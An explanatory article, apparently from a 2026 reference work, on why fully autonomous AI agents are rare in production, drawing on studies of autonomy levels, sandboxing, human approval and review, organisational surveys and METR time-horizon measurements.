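# Why fully autonomous AI agents are rare in production and run mostly in sandboxes

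## What full autonomy, production and sandbox mean

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. In tests, agents now finish long pieces of work alone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This figure is the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

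Organisations that deploy agents give them much less autonomy. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that most of the agents they surveyed stop for a person within ten steps, and that the only agent free to explore in their 20 case studies did so in an isolated environment. They collected their data between April and November 2025, so the agents they describe ran on weaker models than today's. Tests and field studies also measure different things. Anthropic contrasts everyday use with METR's tests, which involve no human interaction and have no real-world consequences. When an agent has access to customers' accounts, its mistakes can harm those customers.

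### Agents and steps

Researchers have no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Both definitions require some independence, which makes it awkward to ask how independent agents are. For its study of actual use, Anthropic chose the simpler definition given above, a model with tools to act, which leaves the amount of independence to be measured.

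A step is one action or one model call in an agent's run. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. An agent might read the message, retrieve the order, look up the returns policy, calculate the refund, issue it and reply to the customer, which is about six steps. The count is never exact. Pan and colleagues asked their respondents how many "steps or cycles" could run before the agent needed a user's input. One team may count a model call and the tool call that follows it as one cycle, while another counts them as two steps.

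### Five levels of autonomy

Most later work borrows its scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role. It illustrates the levels with a research assignment, but the refund request shows the same differences in a case where money is at stake. The user in that case is the shop's customer service employee who hands the request to the agent.

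| Level | Role of the user | What happens to the refund request | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee decides what to check and makes the payment. The agent fetches the order or summarises the returns policy when the employee asks. | The agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the employee edits it. The agent checks the order history while the employee rings the courier. | Either side can hand work to the other, and both can see progress |
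| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks for judgement: would the shop rather send this customer a new lamp? | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | The agent settles on a full refund, prepares the payment and the reply, and waits for consent. | A request for consent before consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides, pays and writes to the customer. The employee can read the log. | An emergency off switch |

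At level 3 the employee has to think about what the shop wants, but at level 4 the agent has already chosen, and a tired employee can click "approve" forty times in an afternoon without reading. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem of level 4, along with getting an agent to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about.

At Level 5, or full autonomy, the agent plans and carries out the whole task, and people can only watch or switch it off. Feng and colleagues think its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because simple errors can compound when nobody steps in. They allow exceptions where a person's involvement would make the result worse, such as when the information is too complex for the user to follow, and where the agent works in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world.

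*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the same scale but defines the top level less strictly, allowing the observer to intervene. One agent it places at level 5 sorts incoming documents at a public-sector organisation and emails each one to the responsible unit, although the system sends doubtful cases to a human expert. Under Feng and colleagues' wording, this agent would belong at level 4 because it still calls on a person when it gets stuck. The same system can therefore count as fully autonomous under one version of the scale but not the other.

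Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, so a customer who chats directly with a shop's agent is the user. A customer who approves his own refund provides no check on the shop's behalf. From the shop's point of view, the agent is supervised only if someone who works for the shop has a say.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that developers choose an agent's autonomy, and that the choice is separate both from how capable the agent is and from what its tools can reach. To make the case they hold the model, the tools, the computer and the request constant and vary only the user's part. At level 1 their example agent suggests search queries while the user reads; at level 5 the same agent returns a finished report with charts and code. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An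 agent that can do nothing but call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The calculator agent has a tiny action space, meaning the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow. (Feng and colleagues discuss this under the name "agency".)

The oil company ExxonMobil gives two of its AI systems less autonomy than it believes they can handle. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates what each system could do and what the company permits it to do on two separate five-point scales. The first system finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It is rated able to pursue an open-ended goal alone, but a person approves its consequential repairs because a badly chosen job to refill missing data can corrupt other systems downstream. The second helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year.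 It is rated able to act under supervision, but the company only lets it advise because installing equipment of the wrong size down a well can't be undone. The paper compares this with employees who are fully able to do a task but must still ask permission first. The ratings are the company's own, so they are better evidence of how one company reasons than of how good its agents are.

The separation between autonomy and capability has limits. For Zheng and colleagues, capability sets a ceiling on the autonomy an organisation can sensibly grant. Safin and Balta add that a task that needs approval with one model may need none with a stronger model, because the stronger one makes fewer mistakes. Even the method Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy depends partly on capability. They would run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then add approvals, then consultation, until it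 reached a chosen success rate, and assign the level by the help it had needed. Two agents with identical settings could get different levels because one is better at the work. So autonomy is separate from capability in what developers are free to choose, but much less so in what they would be wise to choose. A shop can learn something about the ceiling from an agent's long time horizon, but not how much autonomy to grant within it.

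### Production, live systems and sandboxes

Production means use for real work by real users. In their questionnaire, Pan and colleagues distinguished it from pilots, in which a controlled group tries the system for evaluation or as part of a phased rollout, and from prototypes and research artefacts. Their term "deployed agents" covers both production systems and pilots, so their figures for deployed agents don't describe production alone. Of their 20 case studies, 14 were in production and 6 were pilots.

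In a live system, changes immediately affect real records, money, customers or other outsiders. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's actions cannot affect live systems. For example, a shop's payment system is live. A copy loaded with last month's orders and disconnected from the bank is a sandbox. If an agent refunds the wrong customer in that copy, the shop loses no money.

An agent can be in production and in a sandbox at the same time, because "in production" describes who uses its work and "in a sandbox" describes where its actions take effect. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed has an agent that converts software from one form of code to another. The agent writes and tests its changes in a mirrored copy of the real system, and the new code joins the real system only after software has verified it. Read-only access also keeps an agent from changing a live system.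 Another team's agent investigates faults for the engineers who keep the team's services running and writes a bug report with a proposed plan, which the engineers carry out.

### Approval, review and reach

The phrase "human in the loop", often given as the reason an agent is safe, covers very different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, lists people who approve a plan, confirm a transaction, monitor a stream of activity or inspect the final product, and notes that each sees different information. An employee who approves the plan "refund customers whose goods arrived broken" cannot notice that the agent later enters 800 euros instead of 80.

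It is clearer to ask separately whether a person approves each action, whether a person reviews the result, and whether the action can reach an outsider.

Approval is a person's consent before an action takes place. It can stop a mistake before it happens, but the agent has to pause each time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at chosen points, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. A common compromise is to let the agent run until a warning sign appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, and only then involve a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this option alongside approval and review.

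Review is a person's check of finished work before anyone uses it. A programmer can let an agent edit forty files without approving any of the edits, then read the whole change before adding it to the product. This works because the edits don't affect the product until they are added. A payment takes effect as soon as it is made, so an employee who goes through the week's refunds on Friday is checking them after the money has left. To make review possible, the shop would have to hold refunds in a queue. Safin and Balta call this write staging, where the agent writes to a draft or pending record and the change takes effect only when someone or something releases it.

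Reach depends on the action space and on what the tools connect to, not on the person. Safin and Balta make the same point about reversibility: whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, regardless of who authorised it. Risk assessors have begun to score these properties separately. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates autonomy apart from the authority to act, the number of systems within reach, the scale of possible harm and the ease of undoing it. A top score on any one of its twelve dimensions puts the agent in the highest risk tier, even if its autonomy is low.

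An agent can therefore be harmless when unattended or dangerous when supervised. Safin and Balta describe one that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. Nobody approves anything it does, but the worst likely outcome is a poor briefing. In another of their examples, an official triggers every step, and the agent updates a database record or sends a formal notification. If the official picks the wrong name, the notice goes to the wrong person even though a human has full control.

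An agent's autonomy appears to be a poor guide to how dangerous its actions are. Anthropic had its model Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk, using a sample of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Routine checks of system health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are a model's estimates, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated.

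### The claim to test

The claim is that free planning, no human check and effects on outsiders seldom occur together. This is more exact than saying that organisations do not trust agents, and that precision is needed if autonomy and danger can occur separately. An agent plans freely when it works out its own course. In a structured workflow, by contrast, developers fix the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent completes each one. Any two of the three conditions can occur together without contradicting the claim. An agent may plan freely without a human check in a sandbox, pay small refunds without a check by following a fixed sequence, or plan freely and deal with customers while an employee approves each message.

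Safin and Balta call an agent with high autonomy and far-reaching powers a "transformative agent". Their example handles a procurement from start to finish and writes to the authoritative records at every step. They judge that such agents face the highest barrier to deployment. Anthropic found the corresponding part of its own data, where both autonomy and risk were high, "sparsely populated but not empty", and suspected that many of the riskiest entries were evaluations.

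One of Safin and Balta's worked examples comes close to the full combination. A tool that matches citizens' projects with public funding uses an agent to turn each programme's written criteria into executable rules, and the agent writes those rules to the database without a person approving each one. A wrong rule could hide a grant from someone entitled to it. The agent does not plan freely, though, because it does one job in a place the developers fixed for it.

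## How much autonomy deployed agents are given

The most detailed account of how organisations restrict their agents comes from Pan and colleagues, who used interviews and a questionnaire in 2025 to gather evidence from the engineers who build them. The 2026 evidence comes from more varied sources, including one AI company's records of how people use its models, interviews with 25 organisations, and several surveys of managers. The reported share of organisations that let agents act alone ranges from zero to more than half, and much of this variation comes from how the questions were worded.

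### What builders reported in 2025

Pan and colleagues started with agent teams they already knew at large technology companies, then used what they learned to choose teams in other industries and at companies of other sizes. Two to five researchers interviewed each team for 30 to 90 minutes. To find out whether the patterns from the interviews held more widely, they wrote a 47-question survey and circulated it at events for agent developers, through an online course and on social media. Of the 306 valid responses, 86 described an agent in production or in a pilot.

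Respondents could skip any question, and 60 of the 86 answered the one about steps. Of those 60, 68% (about 41) said their agent runs for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% (about 28) said fewer than five. About 19 systems, roughly a third, ran for more than ten steps. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points for the 68% figure.

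An agent may stop after eight steps because it isn't allowed to continue or because its job is done. The refund agent described earlier finishes in about six steps, and it could count among the 68% even if it paid the customer without asking anyone, because the next human input arrives with the next request. The count also doesn't distinguish between kinds of steps, so five database searches count the same as five payments. It is a reasonable measure of how long agents go without human input, but a poor measure of how closely anyone supervises them.

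In interviews, the teams said they limited steps on purpose because the problems were complex, the agent's planning was unpredictable and extra steps took more time.

Research prototypes in the full survey ran for substantially more steps than deployed agents. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that teams try out a lot of autonomy early and cut it back for deployment. That may well be right, but the survey compared different systems at one moment rather than following the same systems over time. Some of the long-running prototypes probably never reached users, and others may have been early versions of agents that now run for longer in production.

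In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One of these agents helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, in that order. The agent works out how to do each step. Many teams had turned an existing business process into a workflow for an agent, which also kept human experts involved at familiar points.

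Of the other four agents, only the sandboxed one mentioned earlier explored freely. The other three had no fixed workflow, but their freedom was still limited. The evidence linking free planning to sandboxes therefore comes from a single agent at a single company. Two other teams, whose agents had less freedom, also tested their agents' changes in a sandbox before releasing them. The study shows that a free-planning agent can do useful work in isolation, but not how many such agents run on live systems elsewhere, because a sample of 20 hand-picked cases could easily miss them.

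In the survey, the main users of deployed agents were the organisation's own employees in 52% of cases, outside customers in 40% and other software in 8%. Interviewed teams said they released agents internally first because mistakes do less damage there and experts are nearby to catch them.

It is hard to tell which way the sample is biased. Companies decide whether their engineers may talk to researchers, and one with a risky unattended agent has good reason to refuse. But people who attend an agent conference at Berkeley are probably more ambitious with agents than people at the average company. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how developers approach deployment, and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

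### What Anthropic found in its usage records

Anthropic's February 2026 study relies on usage records, so it doesn't depend on people describing their own agents accurately. One source is the sample of almost a million tool calls, or single actions, mentioned earlier. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only examine each action in isolation. The other is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it could follow sessions from start to finish. However, Claude Code is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software.

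Of the sampled tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible (Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer).

The 73% figure is an estimate, because Anthropic had Claude judge from the context of each call whether a person was involved. When staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it had found nobody involved, but it sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as upper bounds on human involvement at the time of the action. The share of work that someone eventually checks could be higher than 73%, because a customer's employees may review it later in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

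The 0.8% figure is the share of single actions that are irreversible. The share of jobs that include at least one irreversible action is probably much higher, but Anthropic had no reliable way to group the calls into jobs and measure it. The refund agent takes about six steps, and two of them, the payment and the reply to the customer, are hard to reverse. A coding agent might edit files two hundred times before it does anything permanent. A sample of single calls gives the most weight to agents that make many calls, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls.

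Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Possible reasons for the fall, according to Anthropic, include a doubling of the number of users and people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

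Experienced users let Claude act without approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share was above 40%. Experienced users interrupted Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times. A new user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, since they can reject the action instead, while a user who has turned approvals off has to watch and step in.

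Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still actively supervise the agent. Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic raises some of them itself. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and the product's default settings required new users to approve each action. Turns without approval pauses may also run longer, leaving more time to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with the tool from the start. The figures do show that users who turn off approval have not necessarily stopped paying attention.

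Claude also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, an agent that asks which approach its user prefers behaves like a level 3 agent, where the user is a consultant, even if the user has allowed it to run without approvals.

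### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its argument is that the longest turns grew steadily, when they should have jumped with each new model if their length depended only on the models' abilities. This suggests that users were gradually trusting the tool with more, and that the existing models could have worked for longer all along. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

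Both points have other explanations. Users don't all switch to a new model on the day it appears, so even a sudden improvement could produce a smooth curve. Anthropic was also improving the product daily. The figures from its staff fit an overhang, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that Claude got better, so people had less to correct, which would mean autonomy was keeping up with ability.

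Anthropic also compares its figures with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Only one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. That figure measures how long Claude ran, while METR's measures how long a person would need to do the work. A model that finishes five hours of human work in half an hour would do more than that in a 42-minute turn. Anthropic notes this difference and does not try to convert one number into the other.

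Besides the difference in conditions mentioned earlier, a turn in Claude Code ends as soon as Claude asks a question, even if the task continues for hours afterwards. Many turns are also short because the request was small, such as correcting a typo, and not because the user limited the agent's autonomy. Few organisations would leave an agent unsupervised on work it gets wrong half the time, although a 50% success rate is convenient for comparing models.

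An overhang probably exists, at least in programming, though these comparisons don't show how large it is. ExxonMobil, as described earlier, also lets its AI do less than it thinks the AI can do. By ExxonMobil's reasoning, an overhang need not be a mistake, because even a more capable model would leave some risk of an expensive error.

Anthropic expects the autonomy given to agents to vary by field. Programmers can test code by running it, and can compare and review changes before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take significant effort, so trust may grow more slowly. Most of Anthropic's evidence for the overhang comes from Claude Code, which is used for programming, the field where agents are easiest to trust.

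### Coding agents later in 2026

Later figures for Claude Code suggest that people decide what to do and leave the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

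Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Novices' prompts typically led to about five actions and experts' to about twelve. The study counts as experts people who show a good understanding of the task, whether or not they can program. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution. So even when Claude did most of the planning, it usually returned to the user fairly soon.

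The average of ten actions matches the ten-step threshold in Pan and colleagues' survey, but the two figures measure different things. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent could run before it needed a person, while Anthropic counted how many actions Claude took before the next prompt, in a single product. The June study also covers only interactive sessions, in which a person types prompts. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. That use probably includes much of the unattended work, such as agents started overnight by a script, so the study is least informative about the settings where full autonomy is most likely.

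Since August, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans no longer ask users to approve each action by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Instead, an automated check examines the actions and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Large companies' accounts kept the old default at first so their administrators could review the change. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on the individual and team plans.

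Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Those who did see the prompts approved 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic sells these products and gains from longer runs, so its case for the change should be read with some caution, but the usage figures come from its own records and fit what it had reported in February.

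The new default makes the February figures harder to apply to the present, because some of the human involvement that Anthropic measured then came from a setting that made people click "approve". Without that setting, involvement drops without anyone deciding that the agent is more trustworthy. People still check the work in other ways. Anthropic describes teams at the software company Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro whose agents work unattended, with engineers reviewing the finished code changes instead of approving actions along the way. For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

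### Interviews and surveys of organisations in 2026

For *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, interviewed practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. The interviews covered how organisations build, use and govern agents, including well beyond programming. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) summarises the responses. None of the organisations reported deploying agents with unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a set point, where a person has to review or approve its work before it continues. They mostly deployed agents for structured tasks where someone could validate the outcome and where errors were limited or reversible.

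According to *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper, organisations commonly required approval for actions that can't be undone, such as payments and deleting data. In customer support, agents searched internal documents and drafted replies, which employees then corrected and sent. The researchers approached 74 organisations, and 25 agreed to take part within the time available. Nine of the 25 were Japanese, and four were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, which sell agents or the models that run them and so have an incentive to appear careful. The paper describes its results as illustrative, and nobody independently checked the organisations' answers.

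"Unrestricted" is also a very strict standard. A company that lets an agent pay any refund up to 500 euros, at any hour and without supervision, has still restricted it, so it could truthfully give the same answer as a company that approves every message. The interviews are good evidence that organisations set limits on their agents, particularly on irreversible actions, but much weaker evidence of how tight those limits are.

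The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed organisations on whether they let agents put code or system changes into production after automated tests, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August results. Of 140 respondents, 27% said their organisation already allows this for some low-risk agents, and 20% said it was working towards allowing it within a year. Another 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, 16% did not deploy autonomous agents, and the rest were unsure.

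Among organisations with autonomous agents, the reported share that allowed unreviewed changes or planned to allow them fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The August figure consisted of 32% that already allowed them and 24% that were working on it. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), an article on the July survey of 157 enterprises, gives the July figure as two-thirds, probably because it counts everyone who answered.

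It is unlikely that so many companies changed their rules in a month. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part, and more of the August group had the final say on buying AI. Plumb notes that the figure also fell among those buyers alone, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share can't explain the whole fall, but the buyers were different people each month too. Part of the fall may also come from people who no longer expect to remove human review next year, since plans are easier to change than permissions. The August figure for current practice, about a quarter of respondents, is more useful than the trend.

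### Why the survey answers conflict

Other surveys seem to show that agents are given more autonomy. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers by the market research company Vanson Bourne, in which over half said their AI can act on its own. The consulting firm EY and the research company Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions.

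Some surveys report very low figures. The Russian trade publication Sostav.ru reports that only one company in ten allows agents to make decisions without a person (*Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, 2026). In *Bringing Agentic AI to the Heart of the Enterprise*, a commercially sponsored report from Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, only 6% of respondents said their organisation fully trusts agents to handle core processes from start to finish.

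These answers can all be honest. Suppose the online shop lets its agent read complaints, look up orders and pay refunds of up to 50 euros on its own, while an employee approves larger refunds. The shop's manager could then answer as follows.

| Source | Who answered | What the question covered | Result | The shop's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers | AI can act on its own | Over half | Yes |
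| EconoTimes | 1,754 senior leaders | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% | Yes, if small refunds add up to something "material" |
| Plumb | 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members | Some agents put changes into production without human review | 27% | No, because the agent doesn't change software |
| Sostav.ru | Companies | Agents may make decisions without a person | 10% | Yes for a lamp, no for a sofa |
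| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | People answering for their organisation | Full trust in agents to run core processes end to end | 6% | No |
| Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama | Practitioners in 25 organisations | Unrestricted autonomy | None | No |

The broadest wording produces the highest figure. "Can act on its own" covers an agent that sorts email as well as one that moves money, and a large organisation can answer yes if it has a single such agent. The EY question is limited to important decisions, but it combines "make" with "approve", and respondents must each decide what is material. "Fully trusts" and "unrestricted" are so strict that a single reservation is enough for a no. The VentureBeat question is the clearest of these because it names both the action and the missing check, but it covers only changes to software and systems.

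Who answers a survey also matters. Pan and colleagues questioned people who build agents and know where the approval step is. The EY respondents were senior leaders, who may know only that the company has bought an "autonomous" product. In *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, Kobie (2026) reports on a survey which found that companies aren't ready for autonomous AI and that respondents with technical skills were the most pessimistic. If that holds more generally, executives will report more autonomy than engineers at the same companies.

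Many of these surveys also have a commercial purpose. EY, which advises companies on managing AI, reported the 41% alongside a finding that only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. A large gap between what agents may do and how well companies control them is good for an adviser's business. In the Harvard Business Review Analytic Services report, the sponsor uses the low level of trust to introduce its own view of what companies should invest in. This doesn't make the numbers false, but a sponsor has some influence over which questions get asked and which answers make the headline.

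EY's press release reports that 99% of organisations had at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year that needed intervention or repair. For nearly everyone to say yes, the category must include very minor faults, which suggests how broad such questions can be. The answer also implies that somebody usually noticed the problem and stepped in, so the 41% whose agents make or approve important decisions have not necessarily left those agents unattended.

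### How far the 2025 figures still hold

The teams that named their models in interviews with Pan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which were among the best available at the time. If unreliable models were the main reason for short runs, the limit of about ten steps should have risen as models improved. Nobody has repeated the survey, so there is no direct way to check. Pan and colleagues say they are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would also avoid relying on builders' accounts of their own agents.

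The step counts are probably out of date for coding agents. Claude Code no longer asks most individual users about each action, and some teams leave agents running overnight. Better models should also have the quickest effect in programming, because tests catch many mistakes and changes stay in a draft until someone accepts them. A stronger model also avoids some errors when approving insurance claims or writing to customers, but it doesn't provide a test suite or a draft stage, so there is less reason to expect that the 2025 limits have changed in those fields.

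People have kept control of some decisions even as newer models have become available. The organisations that the OECD interviewed in 2026 still required human approval for payments and deletions. In VentureBeat's August survey, 42% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents expected to keep human review of production changes for the foreseeable future. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code still made most of the planning decisions, though they left most of the execution to the agent.

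None of these sources measures whether the same agents plan freely, act without a human check and affect outsiders. Pan and colleagues recorded how their 20 cases plan and where they act, but the larger survey gives separate percentages for steps and users, so we can't tell how many of the 19 or so long-running agents serve customers. Anthropic scored autonomy and risk for the same actions, but could not see whether someone reviewed the work later. The business surveys mostly cover what companies permit, which their agents may rarely do. All of this evidence is consistent with the full combination being rare, but no one has yet counted how often it occurs.

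## Why small error rates limit long unattended runs

An agent that rarely gets a step wrong can still fail most of its long jobs, because a long job contains many steps. When Pan and colleagues asked people who build agents about their main challenges, core technical performance ranked first, with 38%. That category includes reliability, defined in the study as consistently correct behaviour over time.

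### How errors add up

Suppose each step of a job succeeds with probability p, independently of the other steps, and nobody repairs mistakes, so one failed step ruins the job. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability p to the power n. At 99% per step, the six-step refund described earlier succeeds about 94% of the time, a 10-step job about 90%, and a 100-step job only about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
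|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent's error rate per step falls to a tenth, it can run about ten times as many steps with the same overall success rate. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, an agent can get only about one step in 10,000 wrong.

Regular checks reduce the amount of work an agent has to redo. In the 100-step job with a 99% success rate per step, if someone checks the work after every ten steps, catches every mistake and makes the agent redo the faulty block, the job takes about 111 steps on average. If the only check comes at the end and the agent has to start again after each failure, it takes about 273. Stopping within ten steps, as most of the surveyed agents did, can therefore save a lot of work, provided the checks don't take too much effort.

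### Time horizons and constant hazard

Steps differ too much for one success rate to describe them all, so METR measures whole tasks. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually defines a task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

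*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation for these curves. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need. This is a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

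Under this rule, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 to the power t/T, where T is the 50% horizon. Setting that chance equal to a required success rate q and solving for t gives the horizon at q:

horizon at q = 50% horizon × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

Ord's formula multiplies the 50% horizon by about 0.32 for 80% success and by about 0.0145, or 1/69, for 99%. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. By the formula, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success becomes about 8.7 hours at 80%, 4.1 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%. Nobody has measured these shorter horizons.

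### What the measurements show

METR has published 80% horizons for earlier models, and they are shorter than the formula predicts. Ord compared his prediction with METR's measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the formula gives 44 minutes at 80%, but METR's figure was 25, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, where the formula gives nearly four.

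Part of the shortfall for Opus 4.6 comes from how METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves can also double the 80% horizon of recent models. The failures on easy tasks are still real, though, and they matter to any organisation that wants to leave an agent unattended.

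An analysis by Gus Hamilton has since persuaded Ord that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on, rather than staying constant. If so, agents would do better than the original formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds a number for how the risk changes over time. A value of 1 means constant risk, and anything lower means declining risk. He estimated values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. Applying that range to a 27-hour horizon gives the following results.

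| Required success rate | Constant risk | Declining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 to 7.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 to 3.3 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 to 15 minutes |

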